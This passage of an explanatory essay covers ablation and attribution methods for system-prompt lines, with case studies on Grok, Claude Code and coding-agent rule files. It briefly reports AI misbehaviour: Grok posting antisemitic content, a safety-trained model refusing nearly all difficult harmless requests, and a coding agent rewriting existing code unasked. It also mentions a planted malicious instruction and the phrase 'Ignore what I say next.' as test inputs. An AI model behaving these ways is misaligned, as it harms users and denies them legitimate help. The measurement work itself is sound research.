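| None | 50% | 0.063 |
| 5 successes in 10 | 50% | 0.013 |
| 9 successes in 9 | 0.1% | Less than 0.001 |

The untested message comes first. The message with 5 successes in 10 is just as uncertain, but one more run would change little because its true rate may be very close to the threshold.

Kher and colleagues compared this method with giving every input the same number of runs. The method needed 43–44% fewer runs for similar accuracy on two sets of agent tasks, and over 50% fewer on a comparison of two chatbots. On 100 harmful requests, it saved no runs at a threshold of 95%, because the model refused almost all of them and confirming that a refusal rate is above 95% takes many runs for every request. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54–84% fewer runs on the same requests.

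To compare two systems, the method adds the expected reductions for both and runs both on the chosen input. In a simulation with half as many runs per system as there were inputs, this identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal allocation. The shop could treat the full prompt and the prompt without line 4 as the two systems.

Kher and colleagues count inputs above a threshold, whereas a line's effect is a difference between average rates, so the shop would have to adapt their method. It should also calculate a rate for each message and then average those rates, because pooling all the runs would give too much weight to the uncertain messages, which the method runs most often. Kher and colleagues treat the inputs as fixed, so their intervals don't include the uncertainty about how the line would affect new messages.

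The shop can use the same idea to allocate runs among lines. After 100 runs per arm, line 4's interval may already lie well beyond the smallest effect that matters, while line 6's still extends from −7 to +9 points. The shop can then stop testing line 4 and use the remaining runs on line 6.

If the shop recalculates the interval after every batch and stops as soon as it excludes zero, it will find false effects in more than 5% of useless lines, because each look at the data is another chance for an unlucky streak. The Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on why the shop stopped, but it is only as good as its prior, and uniform priors give too little weight to lines that do almost nothing. A safer rule is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, for instance 5 points wide, whether or not it excludes zero. If the shop stops early because an effect looks large, it should confirm the effect with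 fresh runs.

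## Lines that repeat, conflict with or depend on one another

Lines 2 and 3 of the bicycle prompt ask for nearly the same thing: "Answer in at most 80 words" and "Keep replies short". Suppose the shop runs all four combinations of these two lines, leaves the rest of the prompt alone and counts the short replies. (The rates are invented for this example.)

| Lines in the prompt | Short replies |
|---|---|
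| 2 and 3 | 95% |
| 2 only | 94% |
| 3 only | 93% |
| Neither | 30% |

Leave-one-out uses only the first three rows. It gives line 2 an effect of 2 points and line 3 an effect of 1 point. Both numbers are correct, but if the shop concludes that neither line matters and deletes both, the share of short replies falls by 65 points.

Running the same arms more times wouldn't prevent this mistake. The shop would need about 8,200 runs per arm to detect line 3's 1-point effect reliably, and would still not find the 65 points. It needs to run the arm with neither line, where ten runs would probably be enough to notice the problem.

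### Calculating the interaction

The interaction of two lines is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I=p(\text{both})-p(\text{2 only})-p(\text{3 only})+p(\text{neither})=95-94-93+30=-62$$

In a prompt with neither line, adding line 2 raises the rate by 64 points and adding line 3 raises it by 63. Adding both raises it by 65 points, which is 62 less than the sum of the separate effects, 127. The difference has the opposite sign when the lines are removed from the full prompt. Removing both lowers the rate by 65 points, which is 62 more than the sum of the single removals, 3.

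Much of the −62 arises because a rate can't exceed 100%. Even if every reply were short when both lines were present, the interaction would still be −57. Log-odds have no such ceiling. If the two effects added in log-odds, the rate with both lines would be 99.8%, so the observed 95% still shows some overlap.

In other cases, whether two lines interact depends on the scale. Suppose each line alone raises a rate from 50% to 80%, and together they raise it to 94%. The interaction is −16 percentage points, but zero in log-odds. Percentage points are better for deciding what to delete because they describe what customers will see, while log-odds are often better for testing whether two lines work independently.

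Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects because the estimate combines the noise of four arms instead of two. When rates are near 50%, detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per arm as detecting a single effect of the same size, and four times as many in total.

### Lines that need or block each other

Suppose the shop adds line 7, "Treat store credit as a refund." This line has no effect alone, but together with line 4 ("Never promise a refund") it stops the assistant from promising store credit. Suppose another version of the prompt has line 8, "Do whatever it takes to keep an angry customer", which conflicts with line 4. The table compares these pairs with lines 2 and 3.

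| Pair and behaviour | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Leave-one-out effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 2 and 3, short replies | 30% | 94% | 93% | 95% | +2 and +1 | −62 |
| Lines 4 and 7, promises of store credit | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3% | −17 and −17 | −17 |
| Lines 4 and 8, refund promises to angry customers | 30% | 5% | 60% | 58% | −2 and +53 | +23 |

Leave-one-out gives lines 4 and 7 an effect of −17 points each, a total of −34, although together they change the rate by only −17 points. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a minimal example of this double counting, in which the result is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the result to 0, so leave-one-out gives each an effect of 1, a total of 2. Add-one-in undercounts instead, giving each feature an effect of 0.

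In the last row, line 4 looks nearly useless because line 8 overrides it. If the shop deletes line 4 and later removes line 8, the assistant will promise refunds to 30% of angry customers. Removing only line 8 would have brought the rate down to 5%. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's experiment, a rule about deadlines similarly masked the rule about estimating running times by keeping the agent from attempting the task.

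An indispensable component can make it harder to measure how the others interact. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test of all eight combinations of three components. The four combinations without the name binding component all scored 0%, so they gave no information about whether the other two components interact, and the paper leaves that question open.

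### Choosing which combinations to test

Each added line doubles the number of possible prompts, so the shop has to choose which combinations to run. The table gives the number of arms for several designs.

| Design | Arms for $k$ lines | 6 lines | 250 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $k+1$ | 7 | 251 |
| Leave-one-out plus every pair | $1+k+k(k-1)/2$ | 22 | 31,376 |
| Full factorial | $2^k$ | 64 | About $2\times10^{75}$ |
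| Fractional factorial that separates single effects from pairs | A fraction of $2^k$ | 16 | 512 |

**Pairwise removal** would reveal the shared effect of lines 2 and 3. For a long prompt, the shop could test only pairs that concern the same behaviour. But if three lines are all instructions to keep replies short, removing any two still leaves one, so no pair will show the effect. With just one more arm, the shop could remove every apparently useless line at once. A large change would mean that some of those lines had the same effect, so removing one alone made little difference. However, the effects of helpful and harmful lines in the group could also cancel out and leave little change.

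*Imperative Interference* used a covering array for its 22 prompt blocks. This is a short list of prompts chosen so that, for any two blocks, at least one prompt includes both, at least one includes neither, and at least one includes each without the other. Eight prompts are enough for 22 blocks, whereas removing every pair separately would take 231. However, a prompt that lacks two particular blocks will usually lack many others too, and eight results are too few to determine 231 separate interactions. A covering array is therefore better for finding out that some combination causes trouble than for measuring each interaction.

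**A full factorial** tests every combination of lines, so it can measure interactions among any number of them. It also uses its runs efficiently, because half the arms contain any given line and half don't. The difference between the average results of those halves is the line's main effect. In a factorial of lines 2 and 3, line 2's main effect is 33 points, the average of its effect without line 3 (64 points) and with it (2 points).

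**A fractional factorial** tests a carefully chosen part of the full set. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a design of this kind for four components of a coding agent, with eight arms instead of 16. Applied to lines 2, 3, 4 and 6, it would include line 6 only when the prompt contains exactly one or all three of the other lines. The eight arms are then:

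- none of the four lines
- 2 and 3
- 2 and 4
- 2 and 6
- 3 and 4
- 3 and 6
- 4 and 6
- all four lines

Each line appears in four arms, and its main effect can be estimated separately from any interaction between two lines. The two-line interactions, however, are confounded with one another, meaning that the same comparison estimates more than one of them. To estimate the interaction of lines 2 and 3, the shop compares the arms that contain both or neither (none, 2 and 3, 4 and 6, all four) with the remaining arms. The interaction of lines 4 and 6 uses the same comparison, so if the result is large, the shop can't tell which pair is responsible. It could reasonably suspect the two lines about length, and a few extra arms would confirm or rule that out.

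The paper justifies this design by saying that single removals miss components that help only in combination. Adding components one at a time does miss them. Removing them one at a time from the full set shows that each matters, as with lines 4 and 7, but it doesn't show that they depend on each other, and it misses redundancy entirely.

A more flexible design tests random subsets of the lines, keeping each line with probability one half in every run. In 770 runs, each line is present about 385 times and absent about 385 times, which is enough to detect a drop from 50% to 40% by the earlier formula. Before any correction for testing many lines, 770 runs are enough whether the prompt has six lines or 250. Leave-one-out would take 96,635 runs for 250 lines.

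Fewer runs are enough because every run provides evidence about every line, but the estimate describes a line's average effect when about half the other lines are missing. Keeping each line with a probability of 90% would bring the estimate closer to the line's effect in the full prompt. However, the same precision would take about 2.8 times as many runs, and lines 2 and 3 would both be missing in only 1% of them, so their redundancy would be very hard to detect.

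### How ContextCite uses random subsets

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, developed a method that uses random removals to find which sentences of a context led a model to make a statement. The context might be a Wikipedia article, with a question about it and the model's answer. The method works as follows:

1. Split the context into $d$ pieces, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random list $v$ of ones and zeros, one for each sentence, and delete the sentences marked 0. Every possible subset is equally likely.
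3. Give the model the shortened context and calculate the probability $f(v)$ that it would produce the *original* statement. This takes one forward pass and no sampling.
4. Convert this probability to log-odds, written $g(v)$.
5. Repeat this $n$ times and fit a weighted sum that predicts the log-odds from the sentences that remain.

The weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ are those that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(g(v_i)-b-\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_jv_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

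Each weight is a sentence's score.

The last term of the formula makes the fit sparse, meaning that most sentences get a weight of exactly zero. It adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit of weight, so a sentence gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough. This method, called LASSO, needs fewer removals than an ordinary fit, which has 99 unknowns for 98 sentences and so needs at least 99 removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 removals for a 98-sentence context in an example about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and their combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects.

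Sparsity helps only if few pieces of the context matter, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. There were usually only a few, even in long contexts. They then compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and the similarity of each sentence to the statement, using two models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives throughout. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential piece of the context more than 95% of the time, though this is an easier case because one sentence dominates.

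A system prompt may fit the assumption less well. Many lines could each make a reply slightly friendlier, and the penalty would tend to set these small effects to zero. A weight of zero therefore doesn't show that a line has no effect.

The weighted sum also has no term for interactions. Fitting a weighted sum to the log-odds of the four rates for lines 2 and 3, without a penalty, gives weights of 1.98 and 1.81. Unlike leave-one-out, the fit shows that both lines matter. But it predicts 49% short replies with neither line and 98% with both, when the true rates are 30% and 95%. The two weights also don't show that one of the lines could be removed with little effect. To show that, the fit needs another term that applies only when both lines are present.

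To study a behaviour instead of one exact statement, a shop can replace $g(v)$ with the observed result of each run and fit a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a yes-or-no result. This also works with closed models, but it needs many more runs because each returns only a yes or a no. With hundreds of possible interactions, a shared prior like the one described earlier helps to shrink interaction estimates that are due to chance.

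### How far real prompts depart from a simple sum

If the effects of prompt components usually added together, the shop could test each line on its own and ignore combinations. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner tested this in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026), using a very small task, "3+2=". They placed up to ten solved sums before it, drawn from five correct and five wrong ones, and at most one of seven instructions, such as "Pretend you're a math expert." They ran all 8,192 possible prompts on two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt's score was the probability that the next token was "5", divided by the same probability when the prompt contained only the question.

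Adding together 17 component effects explained 72% of the variation in the scores for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B, according to the paper's abstract. (The body of the paper gives 76% for GPT-OSS-20B, after adjusting for the number of terms.) Including interactions among up to four of the solved sums raised these figures to about 85% and 80%. Two wrong sums together mostly did less damage than their separate effects combined, so wrong examples were partly redundant, like lines 2 and 3.

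A fit that explains most of the variation can still be badly wrong about a particular prompt. The score for the question alone is 1 by definition, but the fit, a simple sum, puts it at 1.60 for Mistral-7B and 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-20B, that is a predicted 73% probability of "5", when the true figure was 22%. Most of the 8,192 prompts contained several solved sums, so the fit describes those prompts much better than the bare question. A shop should therefore always run the prompt it plans to use, even if a regression has already predicted the result.

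The instruction "Pretend you're a math expert." lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 3.06, about as much as "Ignore what I say next." did. The score depends only on the first token, so these sentences may have led the model to begin its reply with something other than the number.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, looked for interactions between instructions that real products often combine. They tested every combination of three output formats (none, JSON, XML), three personas (none, a generic developer, a senior Python expert) and three levels of urgency. Five OpenAI models each answered 164 programming problems once under each of the 27 prompts, giving 22,140 answers.

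The largest interaction was on GPT-4o-mini, which solved 73.8% of problems with none of the three additions. If the separate effects of JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency added up, it would have solved 85.4% with all three. It solved 73.2%, an interaction of −12.2 points. Averaged over the eight combinations of all three factors, the interaction was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, −4.2 for GPT-4o, +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1.

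Jadhav and colleagues call the negative interactions "degradation", but the combined prompt did almost exactly as well as the plain one. Combining the additions removed the gain they had produced separately. For GPT-4o, all eight combinations matched or beat the plain prompt, even though most of their interactions were negative.

The evidence is also weaker than eight negative results out of eight suggests. The calculation is

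$$I=Y_{\text{all three}}-(Y_{\text{format}}+Y_{\text{persona}}+Y_{\text{urgency}})+2\,Y_{\text{plain}}$$

The formula for each of the eight interactions counts the plain prompt's score twice, so if that score were 3 points too low by chance, every interaction would be 6 points too low. The experiment collected only one answer per problem, so it can't show how much the plain score would vary between runs. The significance tests compare pairs of prompts and don't test the interaction. The formula also combines the three-way interaction with the interactions of each pair, so it doesn't show whether JSON and urgency alone would have caused the same loss.

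Another experiment tested every combination of three blocks of safety instructions: a few sentences asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless; a list of eight principles; and 30 lines of detailed rules. The experimenter tried all eight combinations, including no system prompt, on a DeepSeek reasoning model with little safety training and on a related model with more. Each combination was tested with 400 requests to measure refusals and 100 knowledge questions, and the experimenter repeated this three times with new samples.

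Each block made the DeepSeek model refuse far more harmful requests. The shortest block also made it refuse more harmless requests, and combinations that included it tended to do the same. Adding the principles to the detailed rules made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and fewer difficult harmless ones, so the longer instructions didn't make it more cautious. These patterns are only suggestive, because the results varied so much between repetitions that the experimenter ran no significance tests. The safety-trained model refused 98–100% of the difficult harmless requests under every prompt, which left almost no room to see any effect of the blocks.

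### Screening many components with few prompts

*TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) studied how to choose test prompts when each can contain only a few components. Each prompt combined exactly three of 15 instructions for solving maths problems, such as "Think through this step by step". Each design, or set of test prompts, included 21 of the 455 possible combinations. Llama 3.1 8B answered 200 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset under each prompt.

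With so few prompts, the choice of combinations matters. If two instructions always appear together, their effects can't be separated, and the estimated effect of an instruction that appears only once is very uncertain. Xie and colleagues chose combinations so that every instruction, and as far as possible every pair, appeared about equally often. But 21 prompts with three instructions each can include at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, so the researchers could rank single instructions but couldn't test for interactions in general.

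The rankings were much more reliable at identifying harmful instructions than helpful ones. Asking the model to set up equations or organise the information in a table lowered accuracy. Xie and colleagues then tested the three worst and three best instructions from each of nine designs on new problems. The model solved about 83% of these problems without any added instruction. For eight of the designs, the three worst instructions lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The three best raised it by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so even the best result may reflect no real benefit.

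Xie and colleagues conclude that their tuned designs have a narrow advantage in finding helpful instructions. The test on new problems doesn't show this convincingly, because random combinations gained 1.1 points, the same as one of the tuned designs. The only design that failed to identify harmful instructions was also tuned. The experiment is better evidence that 21 prompts can reveal a few strongly harmful lines.

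### Shapley values for prompt lines

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For a prompt, a line's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that line is added, taken over every possible order of adding the lines one at a time. Line 2 raises short replies by 64 points if it is added first and by 2 if it is added after line 3, so its Shapley value is 33 points. Line 3 raises them by 63 points if it is added first and by 1 if it is added after line 2, so its value is 32 points.

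For $k$ lines, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $X$ is the full set of lines, $S$ is a set of lines already in the prompt and $v(S)$ is the behaviour rate with those lines. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the lines in $S$ come before line $i$. Shapley values have three useful properties:

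- They add up to the difference between the full prompt and the prompt with none of the lines (efficiency). For lines 2 and 3, this is 33 + 32 = 65.
- Two lines that make the same difference in every combination get the same value (symmetry).
- A line that never changes the result gets zero (the null player property).

With two lines, the Shapley value equals the main effect from a full factorial, but with more lines the two measures can differ because they weight the combinations differently. Both average a line's effect over many prompts. Lauziere and colleagues found correlations of 0.969 and 0.997 between their regression coefficients and Shapley values, and treat this as validation. Close agreement was likely anyway because they had run every combination, and it doesn't show that the lines' effects are additive.

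#### The cost of sampling

Computing exact Shapley values requires testing all $2^k$ combinations of lines. For the six-line prompt, that is 64 prompts, or 6,400 runs at 100 runs per prompt. Storing and reusing the results keeps the number at 64, whereas a program that calls the model afresh for every term of the formula would need 384 prompts.

For longer prompts, the shop can sample random orders of the lines. For a 250-line prompt, each order takes 251 runs, starting with an empty prompt and adding one line at a time. With rates near 50%, 200 orders would take 50,200 runs and give each line's value a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

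Horovicz and Goldshmidt sample combinations instead of orders. Their method tests every combination that leaves out just one token, plus a random selection of others. It estimates each token's effect by subtracting the average score without the token from the average with it. They found that the estimates improved clearly once the selection covered at least 40% of all combinations, which is about 420,000 replies for a prompt of 20 tokens. Adding only a few random combinations to the single removals could introduce noise without making the estimates more accurate.

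Naudot and colleagues propose a sliding window that varies a few neighbouring lines at a time and keeps the others in place. For a 250-line file, a three-line window needs at most 1,984 prompts. It would detect the overlap between lines 2 and 3, because they are adjacent, but would miss two equivalent lines on different pages. The method also satisfies neither efficiency nor symmetry.

#### What random outputs do to the guarantees

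Naudot and colleagues point out that the usual proofs that Shapley values add up to the total assume each combination has one fixed result. Summing the values then adds and subtracts the result for every intermediate combination equally, so these results cancel. If the program draws a new reply each time, the results differ and don't cancel, so the values may no longer add up to the total.

Suppose the shop uses the four rates at the start of this section to calculate line 2's value of 33 points, then runs all four prompts again to calculate line 3's. The second batch gives 96% short replies with both lines, 92% with only line 2, 90% with only line 3 and 36% with neither. Line 3 adds 54 points without line 2 and 4 points with it, so its value is the average, 29 points. The two values add up to 62 points, but the difference between having both lines and having neither was 65 points in the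 first batch and 60 in the second.

Storing one result for each combination and reusing it for every line restores the guarantee of an exact total. The values can still be wrong if a stored result comes from a single unrepresentative reply. The shop should average many runs for each combination, store that average and calculate an interval for each value.

Despite the null player property, a useless line will rarely get a value of exactly zero when the model's replies are random. Naudot and colleagues show that a line gets exactly zero if adding it never changes the *observed* results, but random replies will usually make those results differ a little even when the line has no effect.

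Naudot and colleagues compared the methods by asking GPT-4.1 mini to name a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. The version with stored results stayed closest to the Shapley values calculated from fresh replies. Leave-one-out varied much more with the number of symptoms, and a sliding window of three fell between them. The test used one model and measured how similar the replies were, so it gives little evidence about rules in a system prompt.

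### Deleting a line or apportioning responsibility

A team that wants to delete a line needs to know how removing it from the current prompt would change the model's behaviour. Someone trying to explain a behaviour may prefer to divide the total effect among the lines. The table gives both measures in percentage points.

| Question | Number to use | Lines 2 and 3 | Lines 4 and 7 | Lines 4 and 8 |
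|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does each line add to the current prompt? | Leave-one-out effect | +2 and +1 | −17 and −17 | −2 and +53 |
| What do both lines add together? | Joint effect | +65 | −17 | +28 |
| How much of the joint effect belongs to each? | Shapley value | +33 and +32 | −8.5 and −8.5 | −13.5 and +41.5 |

A Shapley value of 32 could lead the shop to keep line 3, although deleting it would lose only 1 point. The shop could also wrongly delete line 7 because its Shapley value is only −8.5, although doing so would raise promises of store credit by 17 points. Leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of deleting either line alone. The shop has to measure the remaining lines again after each deletion, because removing line 3 raises the effect of line 2 from 2 points to 64.

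Shapley values are more useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the owner asks why the assistant keeps promising refunds to angry customers. The values for lines 4 and 8 show that line 8 greatly raises the rate of these promises and line 4 somewhat lowers it, whereas leave-one-out makes line 4 look almost irrelevant. Shapley values divide the effect among the lines fairly, in a precise mathematical sense, but they also depend on prompts the shop would never use, such as one without line 1.

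Shapley values also depend on how the shop divides the prompt. If the shop adds "Be brief" as another line with the same effect as lines 2 and 3, the three lines will share roughly the same 65 points, about 22 each. Line 2's value falls by a third even though its wording and the assistant's behaviour have hardly changed. A ranking by Shapley value can therefore put an important instruction low on the list just because the prompt repeats it.

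## What removing lines has shown in deployed assistants and coding agents

xAI and Anthropic have each said that they found harmful lines in their own system prompts by removing lines and watching what changed. Both were investigating problems in deployed products, and neither published enough data for an outsider to calculate the size of the effect. Researchers have published fuller measurements, mostly on coding agents, with effects ranging from roughly zero to 87 points.

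### Grok's old instructions, July 2025

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software behind Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. The update unintentionally brought back a set of old instructions, and Grok began to post antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The update was live for 16 hours, and the team then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. It named three, which told Grok to:

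- speak bluntly and not be afraid of offending politically correct people
- reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering
- reply like a human, be engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. This is plausible, since a line about matching the tone of a post would do far more harm in a thread of extremist posts than in one about football.

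xAI's statement contains no rates, run counts or intervals, either in Engadget's report or in the excerpt that Willison (2025) posted on his blog. The tests needn't have been large to be convincing. If half of Grok's replies in hateful threads were extremist with the lines and none were without them, ten runs per arm would almost certainly have shown it. If the lines instead raised the rate from 0 to 1% of replies to ordinary posts, the earlier formula gives nearly 800 runs per arm.

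It's also unclear whether each line was harmful on its own. All three push Grok towards sounding like the person it answers, so they could be redundant, like lines 2 and 3 of the bicycle prompt, or harmful only together. Grok's later recovery doesn't show which is true, because xAI removed all the old instructions and reworked the whole system at the same time.

### A word limit in Claude Code, April 2026

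Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so while preparing its coding agent, Claude Code, for the new model, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that set word limits. The limit was 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and 100 words for final replies, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the line with the model on 16 April.

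Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, before the line was added. Anthropic traced those earlier complaints to a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, in force from 4 March to 7 April, and a bug, present from 26 March to 10 April, that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Because several changes reached different users at different times, it was hard to judge the effect of any one of them from complaints. Opus 4.7 also had no earlier period to compare with, because the model and the line were released on the same day.

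During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

Anthropic didn't name the evaluation, say whether 3% means percentage points, or publish the number of runs, a confidence interval, or the results for other lines. These details matter because 3 points is a small difference. If the score was near 70% and each arm consisted of one run on each of 500 tasks, the standard error without pairing results by task would be 2.9 points, about as large as the drop. Detecting such a drop reliably without pairing would take about 3,800 runs per arm. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the more evaluations Anthropic ran, the more likely one of them was to show a drop by chance.

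Anthropic attributes the harm to the line "in combination with other prompt changes". That could mean that the line did harm only alongside the other changes (an interaction), or that several changes each did some harm. Telling these apart would require testing the prompt with the line alone, the other changes alone, both, and neither. An interaction might also explain why the early tests found nothing, if Anthropic ran them before the other changes were in the prompt. Or the early tests may have measured the wrong things.

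Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for later changes to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of each line. It will use model-specific lines only with the model they were written for. If a change might make the agent less capable, Anthropic will also give it a longer trial period and release it gradually.

### One sentence about outdated instructions

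The largest effect comes from an experiment that added a sentence. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files were out of date. For example, a file might specify `print` for progress messages when all the existing code used `logging`. In each project, the agent had to add a feature, which required four or five choices between a convention in the file and a different one in the code. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions, so an agent's own preference for one convention couldn't produce the result.

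Xu and Wu tested the effect of adding a sentence that told coding agents to follow the existing code wherever the code and documentation conflicted, and to report each conflict. They tested Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each agent worked on every project twice with the sentence and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

| Result | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
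|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Across both agents, the share of choices that matched the code rose by 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). Xu and Wu calculated the interval by resampling whole projects 2,000 times. The effect is large in both agents, so noise isn't a serious concern.

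It is less certain what caused the effect, because the sentence contains two instructions that were not tested separately. Without the sentence, Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway, so noticing the conflict wasn't enough to stop this agent from following the file. Codex CLI rarely mentioned conflicts without the sentence, so the request to report them may have contributed to its change.

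Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the agents receive the two sources. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the agents follow the most specific request. A better test would deliver the same outdated rule as tool output and see whether the agents still followed it.

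The experiment also covers only projects where the file is wrong and the code is right. When a team is halfway through changing its conventions, the file is right and the code is old, so the same sentence could make an agent copy the old convention.

### Sentences that changed almost nothing

*Beyond Recall* reports a removal test on profiles of people, each about 7,000 tokens long, written to help a model predict how a person would respond to a situation. Five judge models scored the predictions from 1 to 5. The test used 16 cases in which the profile had greatly improved the prediction. In each case, a program found the profile sentence that shared the most words with the question and the correct answer, and the experimenter replaced that sentence with neutral filler of the same length.

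The original profiles scored 0.05 points higher than the edited ones, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to +0.45. This rules out a loss of 0.5 points from the editing, but not a loss of 0.4. *Beyond Recall* attributes the result to redundancy, because several sentences in a profile describe the same habits of thought. A profile of the wrong person helped much less, so the profile as a whole seems to matter.

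Other results suggest that the test was too noisy to support this explanation. When the experimenter replaced the chosen sentence with its opposite, the predictions improved by 0.24 points, and the interval excluded zero. Reversing a sentence that guided the model shouldn't improve its predictions, so the word-matching program may often have picked the wrong sentence. Running the unedited profiles again at temperature 0 also gave scores 1.44 points lower on average than the first time, and 9 of the 16 changed by more than a point.

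*Beyond Recall* attributes this to random variation between runs, but that alone should raise about as many scores as it lowers. The scores more likely fell because the 16 cases came from a list of unusually large improvements. Some of those improvements were luck, so no sentence caused them and a second run wouldn't repeat them. The paper proposes a larger test in which people choose the sentences, with an irrelevant sentence as a control, and another that removes groups of related sentences together.

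An instruction about confidence also made almost no difference in a study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. The system prompt gave ten models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining (declining to answer) and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer, and asked them to state their confidence. A model that wants the highest expected score should answer only if its confidence is at least

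$$\tau=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is 91% with a penalty of 10 points and 99% with a penalty of 100. The models still answered almost every question. Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low. They report negligible changes in how often the models abstained and how often their decisions matched their own confidence. They show these changes in graphs without uncertainty intervals, based on 128 questions per penalty for two of the three question sets.

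At least on the hardest questions, the instruction had plenty of room to help, so this wasn't a floor or ceiling effect. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano's reported confidence on those questions averaged 51%, and its decisions matched its confidence only 19% of the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a deep tendency to answer, which simple prompting can't easily override, but their test supports a narrower claim. The original prompt already explained the scoring and the option to abstain, so the added instruction mostly spelled out what these implied. The instruction also gave no confidence threshold. "Abstain unless you are at least 91% confident" might have worked much better, but the experiment didn't test it. The prompt also asked for the answer before the confidence, so a model that writes without reasoning first could have committed to an answer before stating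 any doubt.

### Whole rule files in coding agents

Many software projects contain a rule file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents read at the start of a session. Removing the whole file is a cruder test than removing a single line, but it shows whether the lines together have much effect.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files for coding agents. Success was 2.4% higher with the files, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Files written by a model didn't improve success either, and they raised costs by 20% or more. The agents generally followed the instructions in the files, which raised costs by leading them to explore and test more.

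*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found little effect on success. Claude Code passed the tests in 53.3% of runs without a rule file and 55.6% with one, and Codex CLI in 58.8% and 56.9%. Khatri calculated that the effects were below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex CLI, but cautions that the experiment was too small to establish this. It had only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, and most were so easy or so hard that the agent always passed or always failed. Such tasks contribute differences of exactly zero, which makes a bootstrap interval narrower than it should be. Khatri estimates that the design would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

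Khatri also picked four tasks of medium difficulty for Codex CLI, on which the file could have raised the pass rate, and ran each task three times with the file and three times without it. Codex passed 7 of 12 runs without the file (58%) and 5 of 12 with it (42%), a difference of only two runs.

In Khatri's study, one project's file warned that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per session without the file and 2.44 times with it, and sessions with the file were about 23% shorter. Khatri found this pattern after the fact in a handful of tasks, so it needs repeating, but it is the effect such a warning should have. The warning couldn't have raised the pass rate much. Khatri examined the runs that narrowly failed and found programming mistakes, such as a bug in an otherwise complete feature, that no fact in the file would have prevented.

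McMillan kept the rule about adding the comment "// @tracked" and varied the rest of the file. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied.

| What changed | Versions tested | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
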